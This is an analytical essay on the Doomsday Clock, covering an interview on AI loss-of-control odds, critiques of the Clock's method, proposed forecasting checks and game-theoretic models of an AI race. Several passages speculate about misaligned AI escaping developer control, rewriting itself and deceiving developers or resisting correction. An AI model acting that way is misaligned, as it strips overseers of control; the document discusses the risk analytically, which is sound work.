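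The alignment problem is hard to find in the 2026 texts unless the reader has heard the interview. The board's two requests about AI concern biological threats and military use. A government could meet both in full without addressing the risk of a system escaping its developers' control in a civilian laboratory.

Shapira also asked for probabilities. He himself estimated about a 50 per cent chance that by 2050 people will have lost control of a misaligned AI far more intelligent than they are. Holz said that he would "probably end up in the ten percent range or twenty percent", with large uncertainties, and that the right figure might be much higher. Five years earlier, he would probably have given a different figure.

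It is easy to read too much into this answer. Shapira later described it as a 10 to 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, but Holz had been answering a question about losing control. He said that he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen afterwards and would not claim that it dooms everybody. Nor is the figure a share of his odds for catastrophe as a whole. Those cover every cause over roughly a century, and they peak at 30 to 40 per cent, perhaps 50. (He would be shocked if the true figure were below 20.)

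These odds are also only one member's estimate. The board has not published any, and its members disagree about AI. Shapira read out an endorsement that another member, Jon Wolfsthal, had written for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Wolfsthal called the book a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity, and he urged governments to act together. Melanie Mitchell, the board's only AI researcher, argued in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI does not pose an existential threat. A joint statement that both members had to accept was likely to call AI something close to a "potential threat".

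### Should rogue AI come first?

Shapira thinks the board has its priorities wrong. He considers nuclear war a vastly underrated danger, but he said that AI is "in a league of its own" because it may arrive within a few years, nobody knows how to control it and the result would be irreversible. To show how control might fail, he used the Morris worm, a program that spread through the early internet in 1988 and disabled a large part of it. Its author had meant to limit its spread but made a mistake, and by the time he noticed, he could no longer control it. Shapira expects someone to make a similar mistake with a system that is better than people at planning and at taking over computers. Such a system might also rewrite itself, and there is no established way to ensure that the new version keeps the aims of the old one.

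He sees nuclear danger differently because humanity has practice surviving it. If the yearly chance of disaster is about 1 per cent, he said, people can probably muddle through for a few more decades.

Holz agreed with most of what Shapira said about AI but objected to his comments on nuclear weapons. Holz thought humanity survived the Cold War largely by luck, and that its chance of surviving was probably below one half. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a nuclear war in 1962 but still came close to one through mistakes and poor information. The arms race that may now be starting has three sides, which cannot all have parity if one of them wants as many weapons as the other two combined. A nuclear war could also start within the hour, without any new invention.

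Shapira's own figures support Holz's position. A chance of 1 per cent a year comes to about 21 per cent over the 24 years to 2050, close to Shapira's separate estimate of a 20 per cent chance that nuclear war will kill at least half of humanity by then. Holz's upper figure for losing control of AI is also 20 per cent. The two events are not equally bad, since people might regain control of an AI system or might never recover from losing it. But on these numbers neither danger is clearly much greater than the other, and a list could defensibly give them similar weight.

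Holz said that the board does this already, naming nuclear weapons, climate, biology, AI and disinformation, and that "we treat them all equally". That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 statement, which puts nuclear weapons first, covers them in by far the most detail, and doesn't mention loss of control of AI. So part of Shapira's complaint holds even if one accepts all of Holz's estimates. Holz, who chairs the board, thinks there is at least a one in ten chance of losing control of AI by mid-century, but people who read only the statement would not learn that anyone on the board thinks so.

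The board's other defence is that AI makes many dangers worse and so doesn't fit neatly into its own category. Holz gave the example of an AI system in a nuclear command centre that hallucinates an attack, after which civilisation ends. "Is that because of nuclear weapons or is that because of AI?" he asked. In 2024 the board had answered its own similar question, about ChatGPT and the launch button, with "nuclear weapons", but Holz left his open. He suggested a better test, which is to compare a world that has the technology or problem with one that doesn't, and see how much all the risks change. He used it to argue for the importance of climate change. The same test would attribute to AI all its indirect effects, including the pathogens, the false alarms and the disinformation that hampers the response to everything else. AI might then rank as the greatest danger even for someone who thinks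 rogue AI is unlikely.

Holz also spoke of a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI. The risk of nuclear war can be estimated from a history of close calls, but there is much less to go on for AI. He is right about the evidence, but that isn't a reason to rank AI lower. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 38 per cent should plan as if it were 20. Uncertainty matters more when the board asks each November whether things have got better or worse over the past year. If the estimate could be anywhere between 2 and 38 per cent, an increase of three points is very hard to detect.

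The board's focus on past events may explain AI's place in the Clock more than any judgement of how dangerous AI is. Holz said that the board tries not to be "too much in the business of projecting" and looks mainly at what has happened. Deepfakes and military AI already exist, but a catastrophic loss of control has not happened, so it adds little to a review of the year. There has been no recent nuclear war either, but the board can count expired treaties and new warheads. It could do the same for AI by recording cases in which systems deceived their developers or resisted correction. The Bulletin's founders, as Holz recounted in the same interview, were less cautious about projecting. In 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, they were already warning that other countries would build it, that much stronger weapons would follow and that an arms race could end in a third world war.

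### Can a yearly setting keep up?

AI changes much faster than the other dangers on the board's list. In 2014 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 40 per cent above its level in the 1800s, and in 2026 it put it at 50 per cent above the pre-industrial level. A board that meets twice a year can easily follow an increase that takes twelve years.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year, so if the best model could do two-hour tasks at one January announcement, the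 best model at the next could do twenty-hour tasks. The board decides on each setting in November, so the evidence behind it is fourteen months old when the next setting is announced, and task length would have grown about fifteenfold by then.

These figures measure ability, and danger need not grow at the same rate. A model that can work on software for twenty hours is not ten times as likely to end civilisation as one that can work for two, and it may even help its owners find security flaws before attackers do. A steady trend is also predictable. If the board expected a tenfold increase, it could allow for the coming year when it set the Clock, and later correct only for surprises. But that would require projecting, which Holz said the board tries not to do. A yearly review that looks backward will describe last year's AI, and the faster AI improves, the less that resembles what people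 are using when they read the statement.

OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks after the Clock's January 2023 announcement. The board's assessment of it came out ten months later, after governments had met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

The Clock has missed faster events than this. The Cuban missile crisis was over before anyone could reset the Clock, according to CleanTechnica's *Doomsday Clock Moves To Three Minutes, Blames Nuclear & Climate Change* (2015). Under Rabinowitch's rule that the hand should follow only basic changes, this slowness is an advantage, because a two-week crisis that ends peacefully may leave the underlying danger much as it was. The rule fits AI less well, because the rapid gains in capabilities are themselves the basic change, and they are not reversed by the end of the year.

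The board reserves the right to move the hand between its January announcements, although every move since 2007 has come in January. That schedule is a custom of recent decades. The Bulletin used to move the hand when it saw a reason to, as it did in 1949 and in June 1998, both times after nuclear tests.

An early move of the Clock would be harder to justify for AI than it was for the nuclear tests of 1998. A nuclear test is a single, dated event that seismographs around the world record. AI improves through a stream of new models, each somewhat better than the last, so it is difficult to say which one should prompt the board to reconvene. The board could choose a triggering condition in advance, as some AI companies and legislators have done for their own purposes, but it has not published one.

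## Can the Clock be wrong?

Because the board has published no conditions for moving the hand, it is hard to say when it has made a mistake. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "This river will flood the town before June" is falsifiable, because a dry spring would count against it. "This river is dangerous" is much harder to test, since the river could stay within its banks for ten years and still be dangerous. Critics of the Clock think "85 seconds to midnight" is at least as hard to test as the claim that the river is dangerous.

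Their argument, set out in steps, is this:

1. A setting does not state the probability of a catastrophe.
2. It does not state a period in which the catastrophe might happen.
3. The board has never published a rule for converting evidence into seconds.
4. So no event short of midnight can contradict a setting.

The premises are true, and Holz has confirmed that the board uses no calculation. Even a catastrophe might not prove a setting wrong. If a nuclear war had broken out in 1992, when the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, the setting would have looked foolish, but the Bulletin had never said that war was impossible or how unlikely it was.

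The board also gives reasons for the Clock's setting, and many of them are factual claims. In January 2026 it reported that nobody could account for more than 400 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium, and an inspector who knew where the uranium was could have refuted that. The board also compares years. Holz told Shapira that 2026 was "the most dangerous moment ever in the history of the clock". Such a comparison can be false even without numbers, just as a person without a thermometer can be wrong about which of two rooms is hotter. The most serious tests of the Clock are therefore comparisons between years.

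### Does a warning need a method?

Alex Barasch, in Slate in January 2018, criticised the Bulletin for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. The Bulletin had repeated its warning for more than 70 years, and he asked, "Do we just wait for them to be correct?" Chivers (2020), in *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*, called the Clock's setting PR rather than scientific risk assessment. He thought the Bulletin's name leads people to assume that the setting rests on an objective measure.

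Even sympathetic writers have assumed that the Clock's setting is scientifically determined. Johnson's *Tick Tock Goes the Doomsday Clock* originally used the phrase "scientific probability", which had to be withdrawn in a correction because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not use scientific methods to choose the setting. The Bulletin's own language may encourage the mistake. In 2018 the Bulletin described the Clock as a "universally recognized indicator", and people normally expect an indicator to track something.

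One reply is that the Clock is a symbol, not a measurement. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, then chair of the Board of Sponsors, gave this answer to a sceptical reporter and added that the Clock's inventors could have picked a very different symbol, according to The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* If the setting is only a symbol, it cannot be wrong, but a president also learns nothing from it. The board evidently means the setting to be more than a symbol, since it needs experts to choose the number.

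The Bulletin's comparison with a doctor's diagnosis is a better defence. Doctors weigh symptoms, test results and a patient's history without putting them all into one formula, and nobody concludes that their diagnoses are meaningless. So Ball and Barasch ask for too much if they think that only a formula could make the Clock respectable. But doctors see thousands of patients, and a scan, a recovery or a post-mortem often shows later whether a diagnosis was right. This gives patients a reason to trust doctors' judgement that readers of the Clock lack. The Bulletin has been assessing a single civilisation since 1947, and that civilisation has neither collapsed nor become safe. The board's members may have excellent judgement about its chances, but they have had almost no opportunity to test it against outcomes.

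The most prominent critic is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who attacked the Clock in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) as a political stunt not based on objective indicators. He cited Rabinowitch's description of the Bulletin's purpose as "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". A warning intended to frighten can still be true, but that intention gives the setters a motive to exaggerate. However, the Bulletin moved the hand back by 14 minutes in three steps between 1988 and 1991, which suggests that scaring people was not its only aim.

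In April 2018 the Bulletin published a reply to Pinker on its website by Chivian (2018), a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Chivian wrote that Pinker "knows almost nothing about nuclear weapons and nuclear war" and perhaps even less about the environment. It is fair to ask who the experts are if the Clock rests on expert judgement. But someone who knows nothing about warheads can still notice that the Clock's setting has no stated derivation, and Chivian does not give one.

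The philosopher Émile Torres answered Pinker at greater length in *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter* on existential threats, accusing him of cherry-picking data and misquoting sources. Torres also defended the Clock in Salon's *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor*, written after the 2023 setting. Torres concedes that the metaphor has flaws (the Clock can run backwards, and it doesn't tick between settings) but argues that the danger is real. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years and starve people thousands of miles from any explosion.

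Pinker would agree with much of this. In an essay adapted from his book, he called nuclear war and climate change real threats that are "nowhere near being solved". The dispute is therefore over what the number adds. Torres's argument gives good reasons to be afraid, but it would support a setting of five minutes to midnight just as well as one of 90 seconds.

### The crisis that didn't move the hand

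Pinker's best argument is that the Clock was set at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but at five in 2007, which he called "far calmer." Those settings imply that the world was in more danger in 2007, which is questionable.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, describes how close the crisis came to nuclear war on 27 October. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines to support its Cuban operations, each with a secret nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped warning charges to force it to surface. The submarine had been out of radio contact for days, the temperature on board had reached about 50°C, and the crew did not know whether war had begun. According to Chivers, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and his political officer agreed. On any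 of the other three submarines, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board B-59, and he persuaded them to surface.

Chivers does not blame the Bulletin for missing this, since the story became public only many years later. He also accepts that the crisis was too short for the Clock to reflect. But the Bulletin's writers knew the crisis was dangerous, even though the Clock still stood at seven minutes to midnight. According to Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*, which reposts a Guardian report, Harrison Brown wrote in a Bulletin editorial on 24 October 1962 that "Midnight is upon us".

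Rabinowitch's rule that the Clock is "not a gauge" of short-term ups and downs answers part of the complaint. A road can be dangerous on a day when nobody crashes, and an accident does not change how dangerous it is.

The Cuban crisis is still evidence about whether the earlier setting was right. In 1960 the Bulletin had moved the Clock back from two minutes to midnight to seven, partly because Washington and Moscow had avoided direct confrontation in regional conflicts. Less than three years later they confronted each other directly over Cuba. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a setting of two minutes means a 20 per cent chance each year of a crisis this grave, and seven minutes means a 2 per cent chance. The chance of at least one such crisis from 1960 to 1962 is then 49 per cent if two minutes was the right setting, and 6 per cent if seven was. On these figures, the crisis favours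 two minutes by about eight to one. So the rule excuses the Bulletin for leaving the hand alone in October 1962, but not for being too hopeful in 1960.

The present board cannot rely on Rabinowitch's rule as easily as he could. Each November it asks whether the past year made things better or worse, which is much closer to using the Clock as a gauge. It cited 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan as one reason for the 2026 setting. By that standard, the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis should also have counted toward the Clock's setting.

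### Settings that measure different things

Another explanation for the Clock's setting of five minutes to midnight in 2007 is that the Bulletin added climate change that year. Pinker was therefore comparing the danger of nuclear war in 1962 with the combined danger of nuclear war and climate change in 2007. Bioterrorism and AI followed in 2015, according to The New York Review of Books. These additions were in keeping with the magazine's interests, which had always overlapped with those of environmentalists, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But each new threat can only add to the total danger, so a Clock that covers more threats should stand closer to midnight even if none of the old ones has grown.

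This is a good reply to Pinker, but it also undermines the Bulletin's headlines. If the settings of 1962 and 2007 measure different things, so do those of 1953 and 2026, and the Clock is "closer than ever" partly because the board now counts more kinds of threat. The Bulletin can't claim both that settings decades apart aren't comparable and that they show 2026 to be the most dangerous year since 1947. It could fix this by publishing a separate nuclear setting, which would be comparable with those of the Cold War.

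The Clock can show the same time under very different conditions, and a reader who sees only the setting cannot tell what has changed. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*, published when the hand moved to three minutes in 2015, pointed out that it had last stood there in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly sixty thousand nuclear weapons. In its timeline entry for that earlier period, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes its own warning that "every channel of communication has been constricted or shut down" between the superpowers. Holz put the number of weapons in 2026 at around thirteen thousand. That is still enough to end civilisation many times over, as he said, so the danger need not have fallen as much as the number of weapons.

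Some critics object to combining different threats in one Clock. Tristin Hopper, in Canada's National Post in 2018, accepted that climate change gave plenty of cause for worry but denied that it was nearly as serious as total nuclear destruction. Chivers similarly wrote that the central estimates of the UN's climate panel are of devastation and millions of deaths, not extinction. The Bulletin's midnight doesn't require extinction, however, so his objection is weaker than he suggests. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, thought the Clock's message was becoming "increasingly muddled".

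Holz partly agrees with Hopper. He told Shapira that climate change by itself "is not at the level of a full-on nuclear war" over the coming decades. He argues for including it because droughts, refugees and disputes over farmland could start such a war. That is plausible, but it makes part of the climate danger a nuclear danger. Without published weights, nobody outside the board can tell whether it has counted the risk of the same war twice.

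It is also unclear whether the hand measures the danger itself or what governments do about it. Lerner (2026), writing for the University of Chicago, describes the setting as the time humanity has left to avert catastrophe, but says the hands move "according to whether steps were taken" against the threats. The two can diverge, as in 1963, when the Bulletin moved the hand back five minutes for a treaty that sent nuclear tests underground but removed no warheads. Keith Payne argued in National Review in 2010 that the Clock overestimated the effects of nuclear testing and formal arms control. Supporters of arms control could answer that a treaty shows two enemies can talk, which may matter more than the weapons it covers. To settle whether five minutes was too much, both sides would need to know what the hand is supposed to measure.

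### Minutes, then seconds

The size of the moves is even harder to interpret than their direction. The record does not fit a proportional reading either, in which four seconds near midnight mean as much as several minutes did when the hand was further away, as long as each move removes a similar share of the remaining time.

| Year | Main reasons | Move towards midnight | Share of remaining time removed |
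|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Soviet atomic test | 4 minutes | 57% |
| 1998 | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests | 5 minutes | 36% |
| 2007 | North Korean nuclear test; climate change | 2 minutes | 29% |
| 2015 | Climate change; modernised nuclear arsenals | 2 minutes | 40% |
| 2020 | Nuclear and climate dangers; disinformation | 20 seconds | 17% |
| 2023 | War in Ukraine | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 2025 | The same dangers continuing; military AI | 1 second | 1% |
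| 2026 | Hostile major powers; failing cooperation | 4 seconds | 4% |

The board moved the hand five minutes after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998, but only ten seconds after the first year of the war in Ukraine. Taken literally, this makes the tests thirty times as serious as that year of war, or about four times as serious if each move is measured as a share of the time remaining. Hardly anyone on the board can believe either figure, even allowing for Bronson's remark that the earlier 100-second setting already reflected some of the tension over Ukraine. More likely, the board had little room left in 2023, since it could not move the hand five minutes with only 100 seconds remaining.

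A critic in UnHerd complained that the Clock slices the time before midnight into "finer and finer fragments". If the board removed a tenth of the remaining time every January, it would announce a record every year and still have about ten seconds left after twenty years. But then only the direction of each move would mean much, and a government that wanted to know how much worse things had become would have to read the board's statement.

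### What does survival prove?

Berezow (2018), in *Doomsday Watchers Gleeful that It's Two Minutes to Apocalypse*, offered a simpler refutation. The Clock has existed since 1947, "Yet we're still here", so something must be wrong with it. How strong is this evidence?

The Clock's setting has no probability attached, so evidence can't be weighed against it. Holz does give a probability for a world without electricity, mobile phones or functioning governments. The middle of the range where his estimate peaks is 40 per cent over a century, or about 0.5 per cent a year if the risk is the same every year.

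At that rate, the chance of surviving the 79 years from 1947 to 2026 is 0.6 to the power of 0.79, or 67 per cent. If Holz's figure is ten times too high and the true risk is 4 per cent a century, the chance is 97 per cent. Survival was more likely than not in both cases, so it favours the lower figure by only 0.97 to 0.67, or about 1.45 to 1. A reader who first thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 59 per cent and Holz's 41 per cent. Humanity would have to survive for more than six centuries before that reader's odds against Holz's figure reached 20 to 1.

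Holz was speaking about the coming century, and the risk since 1947 may have been quite different. But suppose the chance of surviving the Cold War was one half, which is higher than Holz believes. Survival would be about twice as likely if the risk was 4 per cent a century, which is still weak evidence for the lower risk. Berezow's argument would work against someone who had said that catastrophe was almost certain by now, but it is weak against a forecaster who puts the risk at 40 per cent a century.

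Pinker recognises the difficulty in a passage that Stafforini copied from *Enlightenment Now*, where he writes that a probabilistic prediction of something that doesn't happen "can never be gainsaid". He tries to get around this by citing a collection of more than seventy failed predictions of doom, which he takes as a sign that forecasters are biased towards scaring people. But these failures are not independent tests, because all the predictions concern the same world. If it gets through one bad decade, every forecaster who predicted disaster in that decade fails together. The collection is better evidence against forecasters who were very confident than against those who gave moderate odds.

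Survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to observe them, weakens the evidence further. If a catastrophe had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to count it, so people will never find an extinction in their own history, however great the danger was. Holz made a related point when he said that humanity has "had one run at it" and so can't get statistics from its past. The bias is only partial for the Clock, because some people might survive the Bulletin's midnight and report it.

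Chivers describes a human tendency with a similar effect. In hindsight, people assume that what didn't happen could never have happened, and the threats they survived no longer seem to have been threats.

If a Clock setting frightened governments into preventing a war, the peace that followed would make the warning look exaggerated. In his essay, Pinker considers a similar case, the "Y2K bug", which programmers feared would crash computers when the year 2000 began. They spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs and took the credit when almost nothing went wrong. Pinker doubts that they deserved it, because many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either. The Clock's effect can't be tested this way, because there is no world without the Clock to compare with ours.

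Holz's rate also clarifies the dispute over 1962. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". At the 0.5 per cent a year that Holz's estimate implies, the risk would take about 80 years to reach one in three. If Kennedy was right, the world ran at least that much risk in two weeks. Holz could still be right that 2026 is more dangerous, since the risk over the next century might be greater now than it was then. But the risk over the next fortnight was surely greater in October 1962. Because the Clock's setting has no time span, the board can call 2026 the most dangerous moment ever without saying what period it means.

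### What outsiders could check

Shapira suggested to Holz that the board first work out a probability and then publish a table that converts probabilities into clock times, and Holz liked the idea. A table would remove the first two premises of the critics' argument and show whether the board thinks 85 seconds is twice as dangerous as 170. But as the survival calculation shows, it would do little to help anyone test the probability itself. Pinker also regards a stated probability for a rare catastrophe as a "readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", and Holz, who calls such estimates extrapolations, would partly agree.

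The board would be much easier to test if it forecast precursors, which are less extreme events that happen more often and make catastrophe more likely. It could forecast whether any country will carry out an explosive nuclear test before next January, whether Russia and the United States will resume inspections of each other's arsenals, or whether two nuclear-armed states will exchange fire. Such questions have clear answers within a year, and the answers can be stronger evidence than the absence of a catastrophe. With the invented figures for the Cuban crisis, one grave crisis in three years shifted the odds by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of less than 1.5 for 79 years without a catastrophe.

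Early in the nuclear age, for example, many people expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly to many countries. The Globe Post (2020) notes that they did not spread at the predicted rate, and quotes the scholar Benoît Pelopidas, who thinks that a lasting desire to imagine such a history has kept the Clock alive. The forecast of rapid spread was specific enough to be proved wrong, so a board that had made it in writing could have learnt from the result.

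In another passage that Stafforini collected, Pinker complains that experts protect predictions from falsification with words such as "could", "might" and "very soon". For example, no outcome could prove false a warning that AI might help design new pathogens, because the warning gives no date or percentage to check.

Suppose one board member puts the chance of a nuclear test within the year at 10 per cent and another puts it at 40 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The two members score 0.01 and 0.16 if no test takes place, and 0.81 and 0.36 if one does. A single score is weak evidence of a member's skill, because a sensible forecaster can be unlucky. But if each member answered twenty questions a year, the board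 would have 200 scores for each of them after ten years, enough to show whether the events a member had given a 10 per cent chance happened about one time in ten.

Members could publish these forecasts anonymously or after a delay. For example, they could seal them in November and let the Bulletin release them five years later, which would protect members from pressure and let readers see how far they had disagreed. Readers could then use the members' scores to decide whose judgement to trust on tests, treaties and skirmishes. The scores would be a weaker guide to whose judgement to trust on how often a skirmish grows into a war that ends civilisation, because a member could forecast such events well and still misjudge the risk of escalation.

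The board could also publish its indicators in advance, as it partly did with its 2015 dashboard. It might list the size of each nuclear arsenal, the number of working arms control treaties, the yearly rise in carbon dioxide and the results of named tests on AI systems, and say before the year began which changes would count as better or worse. It could still overrule the list in January, but it would have to explain why.

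The Bulletin could also check the Clock without forecasts by dividing its 18 members into two groups of nine. Each group would read the same papers and choose a setting without consulting the other or knowing the current time. If their answers were close, such as 80 and 90 seconds, the number would reflect something these experts see in the evidence, though they might share the same mistakes. If the answers were as far apart as 80 seconds and six minutes, the difference between settings of 89 and 85 seconds would mean very little.

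## How could a warning that binds nobody change what people do?

The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic alarm that gives nobody an order, so it can change what people do only by changing their beliefs about how grave a danger is, whose judgement to trust, or what others are about to do. Even then, a president could believe the Bulletin's entire January statement and do nothing about it. Scholars of security, economics and game theory have described how each of these changes in belief can happen, and some of their accounts fit the Clock better than others.

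### Turning a danger into a security matter

Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, treats moves of the Clock's hand as attempts at securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value so that they accept measures against it that go beyond ordinary politics. A politician who calls immigration a threat to the nation's survival, for example, is trying to securitise it. The Bulletin does the same with nuclear war and the other dangers it warns about, but it appeals to the survival of humanity rather than of one nation. When it moved the hand back in 1991, it was attempting the reverse by telling people that the emergency had eased.

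Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, insists on studying what an announcement does in itself separately from its effect on listeners. A declaration of war changes people's rights and duties even if it frightens nobody. The Bulletin can frighten, convince or shame people, but it cannot put anyone under a legal duty, so it depends much more on how its audience reacts.

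A warning that fails still affects what people can say later. After a public warning, a leader can hardly claim that nobody saw the danger coming. A failed warning can also hurt the Bulletin. According to Vuori, listeners normally assume that a speaker is sincere, but once they have caught someone in a lie, they may expect insincerity the next time. If readers decide that the Bulletin exaggerates, they will be less inclined to believe its later statements, however good the evidence.

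Securitisation theorists name two conditions that help a warning like this succeed. The speaker has to follow the rules for such warnings, which for the Clock means identifying a threat, what it threatens and what people should do about it. The speaker must also hold a position from which others will accept the claim. The Bulletin's statements thoroughly meet the first condition. For the second, the Bulletin has its members' scientific reputations but no public office. Success is also a matter of degree, and Vuori cites a scale that runs from overwhelming failure through "precarious" and "conflicted" success to overwhelming success.

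A warning can persuade the public and still turn out badly. People who come to see AI as a matter of national survival might demand a treaty, or that their own country build the most powerful system first.

Rachel Bronson told Esquire Singapore that the Clock connects with an audience in a way that scientists cannot because it is simple and blunt. Vuori agrees that the symbol appeals to people's feelings, while the written statements appeal to their reason. But he doubts that an image without words to anchor it could make people treat something as a security issue unless institutions already did. If he is right, the Clock should work best for nuclear weapons, which have had generals, ministries and treaties devoted to them for decades. It should work less well for misalignment, which most viewers could not guess from a picture of a clock.

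### Relying on whoever knows more

An adviser can influence a decision without convincing the public. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have the right to overrule a company's directors but seldom do, and executives often approve their divisions' proposed projects with little scrutiny.

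In one model of authority, a boss and a subordinate can choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each can make an effort to find out what the projects would yield. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she cannot tell which. If neither finds out, they do none of the projects.

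Suppose the boss has a 20 per cent chance of learning the facts and the subordinate has a 90 per cent chance. She decides for herself in 20 per cent of cases. Of the remaining 80 per cent, he effectively decides 90 per cent, or 72 per cent of all cases, although she could lawfully have overruled him every time.

The boss still has to believe that the subordinate wants roughly what she wants. The closer their aims are, and the more likely he is to be informed, the less she should check. Aghion and Tirole also show that she defers more when she has too many subordinates to supervise, or when the decision is urgent and each day of checking costs her money.

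The model describes a minister and a trusted chief scientist better than it describes a president and the Clock. The subordinate in the model recommends a particular project, while a government cannot adopt 85 seconds to midnight. The papers attached to the January statement are closer to such a recommendation, since they contain proposals that an official could copy into a policy. But no government commissioned them, and none has to wait for them before it decides.

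The board's advantage in knowledge also varies by subject. Its members include Jill Hruby, who used to oversee the US nuclear stockpile, but a president can ask whoever oversees it now and read secret reports that the board cannot see. Few officials probably knew much about mirror life when the board warned of it, so they had more reason to defer to the board. The companies that build AI systems know more about them than the board or most governments do. An overloaded official who must decide quickly would therefore tend to rely on the companies, whose aims may differ from the public's.

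### Knowing that others know

Even when two governments need no expert to convince them of a danger, each may wait for the other to act. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which each party wants to act only if the others do too.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe describes two colleagues standing at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come and have a drink. Each would get off if the other did. Both hear the shout, but neither can see whether the other heard it, so both may stay on the bus. Even if one sees the other look up, he can't tell whether she knows that he heard. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

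People create common knowledge by receiving a message together, which is how Chwe explains ceremonies, rallies and some advertising. Popular television programmes can charge advertisers more per viewer, he found, and companies selling goods that people prefer when others buy them too are willing to pay it. In Chwe's article *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, he describes a radio soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. Each listener then knew that the neighbours had heard it as well. (A loudspeaker is also harder to ignore than a radio, so publicity may not explain the whole effect.)

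The Clock's announcement reaches a large audience at the same time, and the symbol is old enough for most viewers to assume that others recognise it.

### Two governments and a dangerous technology

A small example with illustrative figures shows how much this publicity could matter. Two governments are developing a dangerous technology, and each must decide whether to slow down without knowing what the other will do.

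| | The other slows | The other does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| This government slows | Gains 3 | Loses 2 |
| This government does not slow | Gets 0 | Gets 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other government slows. A government that slows can expect 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. Only if *p* is above 40 per cent is this more than the 0 it gets from carrying on.

In a hypothetical case, a scientist sends each government the same confidential report on the danger, and both read it. Each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other has read it, and a 50 per cent chance that a government that has read it would slow. A government that hasn't read it will never slow, so each puts the chance of the other slowing at 30 per cent. At those odds, a government that slowed would lose half a point on average, so both carry on, even though both know the facts and would be better off slowing together.

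If the scientist reads the same report aloud at a press conference that both governments attend, each is certain that the other has heard it. The chance rises from 30 to 50 per cent, so slowing now gains half a point on average. That makes it the better choice for both governments, even though the report contains no new facts and neither government has become more willing to act.

The effect grows when each government considers the other's reasoning. After the confidential report, each can see that the other would also put the chance of its rival slowing at 30 per cent and carry on, so its own estimate should fall towards zero. The press conference gives both a reason to slow, and since each can see that the other has one, its estimate should rise towards certainty.

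Publicity doesn't guarantee this result. If each government had started by thinking that only 30 per cent of informed governments would slow, then even after the press conference it would have put the chance of the other slowing below the 40 per cent it needs. If each firmly expects the other to carry on, both will, however public the report is.

Publicity also doesn't help if a government gains 4 by racing ahead while the other slows, with the other payoffs unchanged. The government then does better by racing whatever the other does, and an alarm that made it more confident that the other would slow down would only make racing more attractive.

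*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would do them little harm compared with what the winner gains, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect greater harm, the model can reach what the paper calls the "Trust" world, in which both states prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone. If they expect still greater harm, each pauses whatever the other does.

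Persuasion may have to come before coordination. A warning that convinces both governments that losing control of AI would be terrible could make each willing to pause if it trusted the other to do the same. A public signal could then help them coordinate. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause. Their result depends on how much states fear a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

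### Does AI have a fire alarm?

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument that AI will never have an alarm of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

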